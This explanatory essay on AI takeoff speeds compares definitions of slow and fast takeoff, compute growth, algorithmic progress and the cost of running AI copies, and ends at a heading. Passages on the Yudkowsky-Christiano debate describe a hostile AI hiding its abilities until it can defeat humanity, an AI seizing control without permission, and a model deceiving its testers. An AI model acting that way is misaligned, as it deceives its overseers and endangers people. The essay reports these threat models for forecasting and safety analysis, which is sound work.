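# Slow and fast AI takeoff: how steady compute growth could keep progress gradual, and what could break the pattern

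## What takeoff means and where AI progress comes from

Takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence (AI) goes from roughly human-expert ability to far beyond it. Estimates of its length range from weeks to more than a decade. In *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra (2026) gives the classic measure as the time between artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence. AGI is, roughly, AI that can do the intellectual work of a human professional in any field, while superintelligence far outdoes people at nearly all of that work. Cotra calls both terms slippery, and authors define the start and end of takeoff differently.

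The length of a takeoff matters because it sets how much time people have to notice problems, test remedies and respond. A developer who finds that a model deceives its testers can study the fault, try a fix on the next model and check whether it worked. An eight-year takeoff would leave time to do this several times, while an eight-month one may leave time for only one attempt. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues at the research organisation RAND (2026), raises the further worry that a rapid takeoff could start and finish inside AI companies before outsiders saw much of it.

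*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, by the economist Li Gan (2026), models a lab whose takeoff lasts 18 months at full speed and estimates how long safety research would need to bring the risk of losing control of AI down to a ceiling of about 1 percent a month. The most advanced model starts at about 57 times that ceiling. With every chip working on safety, halving the risk takes 2.9 months, so reaching the ceiling takes at least 17.2 months, nearly the whole takeoff. Gan fitted these figures to forecasters' judgments because nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the risk, so the figures could be badly off. But safety knowledge takes months to build under any plausible figures, and a short takeoff leaves little time for that.

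A small lead also matters more in a faster takeoff. Six months is a twentieth of a ten-year takeoff but half of a one-year takeoff. Cotra gives a military example: if takeoff is fast enough, a country six months ahead in AI could end up centuries ahead in weapons technology, and could then impose its will on everyone else. A six-month lead is realistic. Gan cites an estimate by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the leading country is four to eight months ahead of its closest rival.

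### From Good to the 2008 debate

The idea dates from the early years of computing. In 1951 Alan Turing wrote that once machines could think, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers" (quoted in Muehlhauser 2012, *AI Risk & Opportunity*). The statistician I. J. Good supplied a mechanism, first in 1959 and then in a better-known 1965 essay. He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity, including designing machines. It could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, leading to an "intelligence explosion". Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make" (quoted in organism.earth, *All quotes from Irving John Good*). Vernor Vinge took up the passage in his 1993 essay on the arrival of superhuman intelligence, *The Coming Technological Singularity*.

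Good's argument gives a direction and no speed. It leaves open how long each round of redesign takes and what the round uses up. Those questions were at the centre of a long exchange of blog posts in late 2008 between the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, which appeared as a book by Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. ("Foom" is their word for very rapid self-improvement.)

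Yudkowsky argued that nearly all past progress had come from an improver that stayed the same. Cats, for example, did not change the process of natural selection that produced them, and scientists build on one another's discoveries with the same brain that the first farmers had. An AI able to rewrite its own design would change the improver itself. Yudkowsky compared this to a labourer pushing a wheelbarrow. At a constant speed *v*, the distance covered is *x* = *vt*, which is a straight line. If the speed instead grows in proportion to the distance already covered, so that d*x*/d*t* = *kx*, the distance is *x* = *x*₀e^(*kt*), which is an exponential curve. The AI would make no progress on its own design until it reached some threshold of ability, after which its progress would keep accelerating. Yudkowsky admitted that this was reasoning by analogy.

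Hanson replied with a thought experiment about a company, UberTool, that improves a set of tools by using those same tools, keeps the gains to itself, and emerges only when it can dominate most industries. Douglas Engelbart had come close to trying this. He saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools, and by 1968 his team was demonstrating the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. The team never took over an industry, and it dispersed after losing most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson argued that this was because useful tools require thousands of small insights, which usually build up across a large community of makers and users. An AI with full power to change itself might likewise lack the wisdom to make changes that help.

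The blog essay *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* summarizes Hanson's view of takeoff as a gradual change like the Agricultural and Industrial Revolutions. That summary is fair but incomplete. Hanson was willing to extrapolate to much faster economic growth, but he doubted that one small team or one machine would get far ahead of everyone else.

### What goes into a better model

Both men argued largely from the distant past. Forecasters now also have more than a decade of data on the inputs to AI progress: chips, training data, algorithms and researchers' work.

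Chips supply compute, the computing work of training models, running experiments and serving users. More compute lets a developer train a larger model on more data, meaning the text, images and other material the model learns from. Performance has improved along fairly regular curves as models and datasets have grown. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, training datasets have grown about 2.5-fold a year, from billions of items to trillions. Sarma and colleagues cite estimates that developers will use up the stock of good public human-written text sometime between 2026 and 2032. Developers also train on AI-generated data, but nobody yet knows how fully it can replace human-made data.

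Algorithms are the methods that turn compute and data into ability. Algorithmic progress means getting the same ability from less compute. The safety report gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-5, which probably took less compute to train than its predecessor GPT-4.5 but does better on a range of tests.

Researchers find better algorithms, but a company that wants to go faster cannot simply buy more research talent. Tom Davidson, in the 2023 essay *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, notes that new people may need years before they contribute at the cutting edge. Doubling the talent also less than doubles the pace, because people duplicate one another's work and some tasks cannot be split up. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses a model with no term for researchers. In the model, algorithmic progress depends on compute for experiments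 and on how hard new ideas have become to find. The paper justifies this assumption as plausible and mathematically simple. The assumption also rules out a software intelligence explosion, in which AI researchers speed up progress on a fixed supply of chips, so the model cannot count as evidence against one.

### Three uses for the same chips

A chip in an AI company's data centre can do three kinds of work. It can train a model that the company plans to release. It can run experiments, which include smaller-scale trial runs, tests of new methods, generating artificial data, and training full models that are never released. Or it can run a finished model that answers users' questions and writes code for them, which engineers call inference.

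AI companies spend only a small part of their research compute budgets on the final training runs behind released models. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to final runs. At two much smaller Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax, final runs took about 12 percent and 23 percent of research compute spending. Experiments account for a somewhat smaller share of the computing actually done than of the spending, because chips sit idle more often during experiments. Experiments are expensive because researchers need to know whether a method still works at large scale, and finding out often takes a lot of compute, as Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* explains.

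Serving users takes a share as large as all of this research, or nearly as large. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's split in 2025 was roughly half research and development and half inference. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on research and $2.7 billion on inference that year.

A lab that uses half of its million chips to serve users will need another 100,000 for them if demand rises by a fifth. It can rent the chips if any are available. Otherwise it must take them from research or turn customers away. Turning customers away is a poor long-term plan, because their payments, and the investment those payments attract, pay for the next round of chips. Safety research uses the same supply of chips; in Gan's scenario it gets 5 percent of the lab's compute, while work on making models more capable gets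 50 percent. Demand from the lab's own staff is growing too. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that the value of OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, AI systems that write and test software, had recently been doubling about every month.

### Effective compute

More chips and better algorithms can substitute for each other, so forecasters often combine them into one quantity called effective compute. It is training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms since a base year. Suppose a lab trains a new model with four times the compute it used in the base year, and its algorithms now need only a third as much compute to get the same result. The new model has 4 × 3 = 12 times the effective compute, which means the lab would have needed 12 times the original training compute to match it with the old algorithms.

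*From AGI to ASI* (2026) treats better algorithms as equivalent to having more chips, and gives a deliberately conservative estimate that effective compute grows tenfold a year. The safety report's figures, a fivefold yearly rise in training compute and a two- to sixfold gain from algorithms, imply that it grows 10- to 30-fold a year. Most of that spread comes from the algorithms, which are much harder to measure than chips. Converting algorithmic gains into an equivalent number of chips also works badly for new methods that give models abilities they did not have before.

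The supply of chips determines how much compute is available for training, and it also limits how many experiments researchers can run to find better algorithms. It is uncertain how strongly research speed depends on chips. In the scenario, Gan assumes that research speed doubles when research compute quadruples.

### Stock and flow

The compute stock is all the chips already installed, and the flow is the new chips that arrive each year. Because some chips compute faster than others, the research group Epoch AI counts them in equivalents of the Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. For instance, one Google TPUv7 chip counts as about 2.3 H100s.

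By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Perhaps 16 million were running, since new chips take time to install. The stock roughly tripled during 2025, so about 13 million of the 20 million were added that year.

Suppose the flow had then stopped growing and stayed at 13.3 million a year. The stock would still rise, to about 33 million after one year, 47 million after two and 60 million after three, but its growth rate would fall from 200 percent a year to 67, then 40, then 29. These figures ignore chips that wear out. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* notes that AI hardware generally lasts several years, so retirements have mattered little so far. Even if deliveries stopped completely, the installed chips would keep working. The flow is actually still growing. Epoch AI finds that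 quarterly additions have risen about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023.

### Takeoff speed and timelines

Forecasters use the word "timelines" for their estimates of when AGI will arrive. Takeoff speed is how quickly things change after that, and it can be slow even if AGI arrives early, or fast even if AGI arrives late. For example, AGI might arrive in 2028 and superintelligence only in 2040, or AGI might arrive in 2050 and superintelligence a few months later. Cotra suspects that many people who worry little about catastrophe expect AGI very soon but expect it to change the world only gradually. Sarma and colleagues likewise point out that reaching AGI soon does not imply a sudden jump beyond it.

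Some of the apparent disagreement comes from people measuring takeoff from different starting points. Cotra observes that people who expect AGI within a year or two often have a milder version of it in mind. A less demanding definition of AGI gives an earlier date and a longer takeoff, even if the forecaster expects the same events.

The two estimates are also linked. Davidson defines takeoff as the period between AI that could do 20 percent of cognitive tasks and AI that could do all of them. He gave about a 25 percent chance that it would take less than a year, assuming that training AGI with 2020 algorithms would need around 10³⁶ arithmetic operations. With a requirement of 10³¹, which would bring AGI much sooner, the chance rose to about 40 percent. If AGI is hard to reach, developers may already be using most of the available chips for AI by the time they get close, and chip designs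 may be nearing their physical limits, which would leave less room to increase compute quickly at the end.

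## How slow and fast takeoff are defined

Definitions of takeoff differ in what they measure and in when they say takeoff begins. The slides *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* distinguish how fast AI improves around human level from how fast its effect on the world grows. These speeds can differ because a company can build a very capable system and keep it private, or sell it to customers who take years to adopt it. Sarma and colleagues attribute much of the apparent disagreement among forecasters to such differences in what is being forecast, but they add that plenty of disagreement remains even when people share a definition and look at the same data.

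### Measuring what AI can do

The classic measure of takeoff speed, clock time from AGI to superintelligence, comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* lists Bostrom's three classes: a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Many people now use the words differently. Cotra, for example, describes a slow takeoff as one in which the world becomes unrecognizable within years after AI automates science, which Bostrom would have called moderate. Bostrom's moderate class is also very wide, since it includes both an eight-month takeoff and an eight-year one.

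Measuring takeoff in clock time requires a start date and an end date, and both are hard to fix. AI already beats people at some tasks and fails at others, so it will not become human-level on any single day. Some forecasters therefore use narrower milestones. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) forecasts the arrival of an Automated Coder, which fully automates coding, and of superintelligence. The superhuman AI researcher comes between these two and also has better judgement than any person about which research to pursue. METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, defines takeoff in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) as the time from the superhuman researcher to superintelligence and beyond. It uses "timelines" for the dates of the earlier milestones.

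The measured length of a takeoff can depend heavily on the starting milestone. Suppose a lab automates coding one January, has a superhuman AI researcher the following January, and has superintelligence six months after that. The takeoff lasts 18 months if measured from automated coding and six months if measured from the superhuman researcher. Such milestones are useful for judging whether AI is speeding up its own development, but outsiders cannot easily check them because a lab could pass every one without releasing a product.

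Davidson's interval starts much earlier, when AI could "readily automate" 20 percent of cognitive tasks, and ends when it could readily automate all of them. Davidson weights each task by its economic value in 2020. A cognitive task is any part of a job that someone does with the brain or could do remotely, so even a plumber's job includes some. Davidson thinks the more important dispute is about how quickly AI goes from hugely useful but below human level to human level.

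AI can "readily" do a task if organisations would profit from adapting their software and working practices to it, and could finish adapting within a year if they made that a priority, whether or not they actually do. To "automate" the task, there must also be enough chips to run as many copies of the AI as it would take to replace everyone who does the task. For example, if a model could do any accountant's work but the world's chips could run only enough copies to replace a tenth of accountants, the model could perform accounting but not yet automate it.

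Davidson admits that the 20 percent mark is fairly arbitrary. A few one-off successes, such as self-driving vehicles, could carry AI past 5 percent, and by 50 percent it might already be transforming the economy. World output is about $100 trillion a year and about half of it pays for human labour, so the 20 percent mark corresponds to about $10 trillion a year.

Davidson also considered measuring takeoff by economic growth, for example as the time for yearly growth to rise from 5 percent to 30 percent. Anyone could check that from published figures. But AI's abilities might grow explosively while bottlenecks delayed or prevented the effect on output. Counting tasks avoids this problem, but it is hard to measure what share of tasks AI can do, and the economy keeps creating new ones.

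Davidson's central estimate is that going from 20 to 100 percent will take about three years, and that superintelligence will follow AGI in less than a year. In this forecast, takeoff therefore lasts about three years by Davidson's measure and less than a year by the classic one.

### Measuring what AI does to the world

In 2018 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed a test based on economic growth rather than AI's abilities. A takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. Christiano added that an eight-year doubling should likewise come before a two-year doubling. The takeoff is fast if output doubles within a year without a four-year doubling first. If output never doubles within a year, there is no takeoff by this definition.

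At a steady yearly growth rate *g*, output after *T* years is (1 + *g*)^*T* times its starting value. It has doubled when (1 + *g*)^*T* = 2, so the doubling time is *T* = ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*). At 3 percent growth, close to the world's recent rate, output doubles in 0.693 / 0.0296, or about 23 years. Conversely, doubling in *T* years requires a growth rate of *g* = 2^(1/*T*) − 1.

| Output doubles in | Steady yearly growth |
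|---|---|
| 23.4 years | 3% |
| 8 years | 9.1% |
| 4 years | 18.9% |
| 2 years | 41.4% |
| 1 year | 100% |

A takeoff can count as slow even if growth is uneven. Suppose output grows by 10, 18, 22 and 28 percent in four successive years and then by 100 percent in the fifth. Over the first four years it grows by a factor of 1.10 × 1.18 × 1.22 × 1.28 = 2.03. Output has doubled before the one-year doubling begins, so the takeoff is slow. If growth were instead 3, 5, 10 and 40 percent before the year of 100 percent, output would grow by a factor of only 1.67 over the first four years, and the takeoff would be fast. People would still have had one year of warning, since 40 percent is far above any annual growth rate in the history of the world economy.

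Cotra's measure of takeoff speed, from February 2026, is the pace of progress in physical technology. The baseline is the average pace over the last 20 years or so in fields such as batteries, materials, industrial chemistry, robotics and spacecraft. Cotra supposes that in 2028 AI becomes able to do all the intellectual work of the scientists in these fields, and asks how many years of progress at the baseline pace the fields would then make in each calendar year. At 25 years of progress per calendar year, for example, they would make a century of progress in four years.

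On the fast view, AI improves its own software for some months while physical technology hardly changes, then produces in months, weeks or days what would have taken people centuries. On the slow view, AI also speeds up its own development, but it has to automate the physical side of the work as well, including making chips. Progress is then more gradual, and signs of it appear in the physical world before AI can do all of a scientist's thinking. Cotra also describes a view with no takeoff, in which AI makes research only modestly faster or just keeps it from slowing down.

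Cotra's measure is directly relevant to military power, which depends more on what a country can build than on its total output. It is also harder to apply than Christiano's test. Engineers can track the price and energy density of batteries, but no statistical office publishes a figure for how much spacecraft improve in a year, and Cotra gives no rule for averaging across fields.

### Precedents in economic history

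AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, applied Christiano's test to the past by looking for times when world output doubled in *n* years without having already doubled in 4*n* years or fewer. It found two apparent cases. Between 4000 and 3000 BC output doubled in 1,000 years, and it had never before doubled in as few as 4,000. Between 10,000 and 4000 BC it doubled in 6,000 years, and it had probably never before doubled in as few as 24,000. That period includes the beginning of farming, around 9000 BC.

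The centuries after 1300 came close to qualifying. Output doubled in about 300 years and had not doubled in the 1,200 years before that. But it had doubled in the 1,200 years ending in 1200, so this case does not count. Output also fell between 1100 and 1300, so part of the later growth was probably recovery. The Industrial Revolution is not on the list, because slower doublings came before its faster ones.

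The evidence for the ancient cases is thin. AI Impacts took its figures from a Wikipedia table based mostly on estimates by the economist J. Bradford DeLong, which has very few entries for the earliest period. AI Impacts had to extrapolate to judge whether output could have doubled before 10,000 BC. Output had recently taken 15,000 years to grow by $0.6 billion, and a doubling required growth of $1.8 billion, which would take 45,000 years at that pace.

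If the figures are roughly right, a fast takeoff in Christiano's sense would be rare but not unprecedented. The test also has little to do with clock time. Both ancient cases count as fast, yet the quicker one took a thousand years, too long for anyone alive at the time to notice a sudden change.

### Objections to output as a yardstick

In 2021, Yudkowsky responded to Christiano's essay line by line, and the two then debated it (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). Yudkowsky expected economic growth to stay near 5 percent a year until AI killed everyone, partly because regulation would limit what AI could add to the economy. Scientists can already design a vaccine in a day, and most of the delay comes from getting permission to sell it, so an AI that designed one in an hour would add almost nothing to output. An AI able to build houses would face the same planning rules as human builders. But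 an AI powerful enough to seize control would act without permission, so the first large effect of AI could be a catastrophe.

An AI might also hide what it can do. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* gives the example of a hostile AI with an IQ of 200 that doubles every six months. If it needs an IQ of 800 to build a weapon that would defeat humanity, its best plan is to appear harmless for a year, which would make growth during that year look disappointing.

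Power can shift before economic output grows, even when nobody hides anything. By 1700 European states had conquered much of the Americas and dominated the world's oceans, but world output did not start growing quickly until the nineteenth century. If AI gave one group lasting control in a similar way, that could happen years before the economy doubled. The analogy is loose, but it shows that the order of events can differ from the one in Christiano's test.

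Another problem is that total output hides what happens in a small part of the economy. Suppose that human workers' output grows 3 percent a year and AI adds its own output, starting from almost nothing. If AI's output triples every year, the first one-year doubling of the total begins when AI produces about as much as people do. By then the total has more than doubled over the previous four years, so the takeoff is slow. If AI's output grows tenfold every year, the one-year doubling begins when AI produces only about an eighth as much as people do. The total has risen just 26 percent over the previous four years, so the takeoff is fast. The takeoff changes from slow to fast when AI's yearly growth is a little above threefold. This calculation leaves out AI's help to human workers, which would raise output earlier and make a slow takeoff more likely.

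Price indexes also distort measured output, so a huge difference in technology may hardly show in it. If half of what people buy became ten times cheaper to produce and the other half stayed the same, the old basket of goods would cost 55 percent of what it did. If the first half became 10,000 times cheaper instead, the basket would still cost just over 50 percent.

### The defence of output

Christiano's main defence was that a slightly worse version of a very powerful AI would come first and already be extremely useful. If it is profitable to spend a given sum on an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier it would have been profitable to spend half as much on one that could merely transform it. In the exchange with Yudkowsky, Christiano predicted that AI would become steadily more useful in each field until its output matched people's. AI might then take about a year,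 rather than weeks, to double its impact.

Yudkowsky replied that a system with 95 percent of the right technology can have almost none of the effect. His example was chimpanzees, which have most of the human brain's design but far less than a tenth of humanity's impact. Christiano answered that evolution never selected chimpanzees for building technology, whereas AI companies will be trying to make their systems useful at every stage. Yudkowsky also gave the example of a nuclear chain reaction. If each neutron sets off an average of 0.999 others, the reaction dies out, shrinking to less than a ten-thousandth of its starting size after 10,000 rounds. If the average is 1.001, the reaction grows about 22,000-fold over the same number of rounds. AI that improves AI might have a similar threshold.

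Christiano thought regulation was unlikely to stop the whole world from building things. AI could raise the output of factories, solar panels, robots, mining equipment and chips, and some countries would allow it. He proposed watching for a milder sign, which was world output growing by 10 percent in a single year before any catastrophe. Yudkowsky thought this would be hard to reach, but agreed that 10 percent growth clearly due to AI would fit Christiano's forecast much better than his own. Christiano conceded that a sudden takeoff would be very likely if people could not or would not use AI to speed up AI research, and then one day began to. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano put the chance of a fast takeoff at about a third.

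Using output therefore lets the two sides agree on an observation that would favour one of them. But a doubling of output would be much more informative than growth that stays on trend. If output doubles over four years, the public will have had years of warning that something extraordinary was happening. Growth that stays on trend could mean that AI is weak, but it could also mean that AI is powerful and either slow to spread or still inside a lab, so it is poor evidence that a takeoff has not begun.

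### Smooth but steep

Progress is continuous if it has no sudden jumps, whatever its speed, though people often use "continuous" and "slow" interchangeably. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, compares continuous but fast progress to the face of Mount Everest. Each point is only slightly higher or lower than the points a millimetre away, but the face is still steep. In the example of AI output growing tenfold a year, the curve is smooth and the takeoff is fast by Christiano's test.

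Smooth progress can also feel sudden to people who see only its effects. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes a hypothetical AI whose effective IQ triples every year. Someone publishes a minor paper about its progress on a test in the year its IQ goes from 5 to 15, and it transforms society in the year its IQ goes from 66 to 200. In the fast view, according to a note to Cotra's essay on the blog Planned Obsolescence, AI's cognitive abilities would rise rapidly but smoothly from 2026 to 2029, while people outside the AI companies would see physical technology hardly change and then leap.

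A slow takeoff could still happen soon. Christiano argued that it means AI has a larger effect on the world sooner, because weaker systems change the economy before the strongest arrive. Alexander's graph shows the slow curve above the fast one until they meet. Yudkowsky objected that this comparison assumes superintelligence arrives on the same date either way. In his version, the slow curve starts rising a little before the fast one peaks and reaches the top later.

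### Three test cases

The definitions are easiest to compare using specific cases. In one hypothetical case, a lab builds superhuman AI researchers, which produce superintelligence eight months later. World output grows by its usual 3 percent that year. AI passed Davidson's 20 percent mark two years before the lab built the researchers.

In another scenario, AI improves steadily for a decade. It takes six years to go from being able to do 20 percent of cognitive tasks to all of them, and four more to reach superintelligence. Companies have enough chips to adopt it and would profit from doing so, but few do, and world output never grows faster than 4 percent a year.

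In the last case, a new method raises the share of cognitive tasks that AI can do from 2 percent to 10 percent overnight, and progress then returns to its old pace.

| Measure | Superhuman researchers in one lab | Decade of steady gains | Jump to a weak system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock time from human level to superintelligence (Bostrom) | Moderate: about eight months | Moderate: four years | Not started |
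| World output (Christiano) | Undecided; fast if output next doubles within a year | No takeoff | No takeoff so far |
| 20 to 100 percent of cognitive tasks | At least two years | Six years | Not started |
| Superhuman researcher to superintelligence | Eight months | Four years at most | Not started |
| Years of physical progress per calendar year | No takeoff yet; fast if technology then leaps | No takeoff, if technology keeps its old pace | No takeoff so far |
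| Continuity | Could be smooth or sudden | Continuous | Discontinuous |

The definitions give the most different results for the lab, which matters for safety. The takeoff is over in eight months by the lab's own milestones, before either measure of AI's effect on the world shows any change. A government that watched only economic statistics would therefore learn of the takeoff after it had finished. Davidson's measure gives a longer period because it includes the two years before the researchers arrived, when AI could already have done a fifth of the economy's cognitive work. Those two years would help safety researchers only if the AI of that time had the same kinds of faults as the later systems.

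The decade of steady gains resembles what Sarma and colleagues call the economic sceptics' position, that AI becomes very capable but regulation, the cost of reorganising firms and public opposition delay its effects. By Christiano's test there is no takeoff, even though superintelligence exists by the end. Davidson's six years depend on why companies hold back. Here they could adopt AI within a year but choose not to, so the tasks still count. If adoption would lose them money or take ten years, the tasks would not count and AI would never have reached the 20 percent mark.

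The jump from 2 to 10 percent is the only clear discontinuity of the three, but it has almost no effect on any measure of takeoff. A jump from 15 to 60 percent, by contrast, would carry AI past Davidson's starting point and shorten the measured takeoff. It would also remove the period in which AI was useful but still fairly weak, when people could have learned from its mistakes with the least harm.

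## Why steady compute growth might keep progress gradual

A sudden jump in AI's abilities, such as one from 15 to 60 percent of cognitive tasks, would need a sudden cause. People who expect a gradual takeoff doubt that there will be one, because AI's abilities depend on compute and compute takes time to accumulate. Their argument has five premises:

1. AI's abilities rise smoothly with effective compute.
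2. Nobody can multiply the supply of compute overnight.
3. Finding better algorithms itself takes compute, because researchers have to run experiments.
4. No large reserve of unused compute is waiting.
5. Running many copies of a strong model also takes compute, so the first strong systems are few and costly.

The first premise is that AI's abilities depend on compute. The others rule out ways a lab could make sudden progress, such as buying ten times as many chips at once, finding better algorithms without more chips, putting idle chips to work, or running millions of AI researchers as soon as it had built one.

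### Smooth gains in ability

The best long-run evidence for smooth progress comes from METR, which times skilled people on software tasks and then gives AI models the same tasks. As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, METR fits a curve to each model's results showing how its chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The model's 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 percent. A model with a one-hour horizon succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person an hour, though the model itself may need only minutes.

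From 2019 to 2025, the best models' horizon doubled about every seven months. METR (2026) confirmed this rate in January after revising its set of tasks. Developers made several big increases in training compute during those years, and any of them could have produced a leap. Ryan Greenblatt (2025) writes in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that he had seen reasonable arguments for expecting eight-hour horizons by August 2025. Labs were greatly scaling up reinforcement learning, which has a model practise tasks and strengthens whatever led to success. Progress that year was perhaps 50 percent faster than the historical rate, but there were no very large jumps.

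Whether progress looks smooth depends partly on how it is measured. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the time horizons of 26 AIs on 228 tasks without assuming that each doubling in length makes a task harder by the same amount. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. If AI improved at a steady rate, its horizon would grow quickly while the tasks were short, and then progress would seem to slow down.

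A small gain in reliability can also greatly lengthen the horizon. Suppose a task is a chain of steps and one mistake ruins it. An AI that gets 99 percent of steps right has an even chance of finishing a chain of 69 steps. If it gets 99.9 percent right, it has the same chance of finishing 693.

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reports that people disagree strongly about how far the horizon will grow faster than exponentially as effective compute rises, and that the answer can change forecasts enormously. The evidence for smooth progress so far is good for software tasks with checkable answers, but weaker for longer tasks and work that is hard to grade.

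### Chips in use and in reserve

Few people dispute that compute takes time to add. Data centres take years to plan and build, so even a lab with unlimited money has to wait. The world's chip stock tripled in 2025, but that growth still took the whole year.

A reserve of unused compute, which forecasters call a compute overhang, would let a lab jump ahead without waiting for chip deliveries. A long pause in AI development could build up a large one. Labs have some slack even now. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute budget in 2024, so moving the whole budget into them would have raised their compute about tenfold. But OpenAI could have done this only once, and it would have had to stop its experiments. The fourth premise is therefore only roughly true, because labs can reassign the chips they already use even though they have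 no large stock of idle ones.

### Algorithms that pay off at scale

A lab could make up for a shortage of chips if it kept finding better algorithms. How much progress it could make this way depends partly on whether researchers can discover the important algorithms in experiments that use little compute. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025), a guest article in Epoch AI's newsletter, describes how a team at the University of Chicago tried to find out.

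The team sorted past advances into those that help models of any size and those that help only with a lot of compute. It measured each advance by its compute-equivalent gain, meaning how many times more compute a developer would need to get the same result without it. The team then tested several advances on a version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, about a ninth of the full model's size.

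Three methods that work at any size gave a combined gain of about 3.5-fold: layer normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside the network in a stable range; RoPE, which encodes word order; and FlashAttention, which makes better use of a chip's memory. Multi-query attention, which saves memory and became important in large models, gave no gain in training the small model. The team estimates that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, gives a 10- to 50-fold gain at large scale. Josephson thinks advances that depend on scale account for perhaps 99 percent of the total gain so far.

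The Chinese company DeepSeek is a weaker counterexample than it appears, because it still needed a lot of compute. US export controls limited its access to the best chips, yet it trained its V3 model in about 2.8 million chip-hours. Meta had used 30.8 million hours on better chips for the largest Llama 3.1 model. But Josephson notes that DeepSeek's most effective methods were ones that work best at scale.

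The team ran these experiments at only one small size, so it had to rely on earlier papers to judge what happens in large models. It measured how well a model predicts text, which is only loosely related to what the model can do, and it left out the later stages of training. Josephson also reports Davidson's objection that researchers may be able to extrapolate from small experiments, and that algorithmic progress has not slowed even though only a few labs can afford the largest runs. Josephson replies that "small" now means dozens or hundreds of H100s at a leading lab, which would have been a great deal of compute a few years ago.

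A 2025 paper, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested the idea at several scales. According to Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, the paper compared the transformer with the LSTM, an older design that reads text one word at a time. The transformer's gain over the LSTM was about sixfold in training runs of about 10¹⁵ operations and 28-fold at 10¹⁷. The paper extrapolated to a 91-fold gain at the scale of the first transformer in 2017.

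The paper estimates that algorithms improved 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025 for developers whose compute grew at the historical rate, but only 155-fold for a developer whose compute stayed at 10¹⁸ operations. Those gains imply doubling times of about 7 and 13 months. Nearly all of the 155-fold gain came from switching to the transformer, which a developer can do only once.

These figures also concern text prediction. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers has probably brought the largest recent leap in what models can do, but nobody has cleanly measured how its benefits change with scale. Forethought suspects that the benefits depend heavily on scale, because if a small model never solves a problem, training has no success to reinforce.

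Forethought concludes that dependence on scale could raise or lower the odds of a software intelligence explosion. If more compute opens up new kinds of algorithm, past progress at a fixed level of compute overstates how much a lab could achieve without adding chips. But a lab that stopped adding chips at 10³² operations per training run might find many powerful methods that nobody could have noticed at 10²⁷. The third premise is well supported as a description of how researchers found past algorithms, but less certain as a limit on AI researchers working with far more compute.

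### The cost of running copies

The opposing view is that the first AI able to do research would immediately become an enormous workforce. *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, describes hundreds of millions of copies automating AI research and making a decade's worth of algorithmic progress, a gain of at least 100,000-fold, in a year or less.

However, each copy needs chips, and newer models can need a lot of them. Developers now train models to reason at length before they answer, and models generally do better when they reason for longer. The first system to match a top researcher may therefore need a great deal of compute for every task. Suppose a lab sets aside 400,000 chips to run AI researchers. It could run four million copies if each chip can handle ten, but only 40,000 if long reasoning means that each copy needs ten chips.

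Long reasoning could slow takeoff in two ways. The AI workforce would start small and grow only as chips arrived and copies became cheaper to run, so research would speed up gradually. People would also have some warning, because a lab could demonstrate an ability at great expense before anyone could afford to use it widely.

Capable AI has turned out to be cheap, which is a problem for this argument. The industry newsletter Latent.Space tested OpenAI's model heavily before its release, and its *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the model as an AI engineer that costs less than $6 an hour. At $6 an hour, running one copy around the clock costs about $53,000 a year. The roughly $5 billion that OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024 would pay for about 95,000 copies for a year. A hundred million copies would cost more than $5 trillion a year, about 5 percent of world output.

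A lab therefore couldn't afford hundreds of millions of copies at that price, but it may not need so many. A workforce of 95,000 engineers working around the clock would be far larger than any AI company's research staff. GPT-6 Astra does not match the best human researchers, and the first system that does may cost much more to run. If so, the lab could still train its next model on the best results of that expensive reasoning, so that the new model reaches the same answers with less reasoning. "Few and costly" is the weakest of the five premises, although running costs do limit how many copies a lab can have.

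### If all five premises hold

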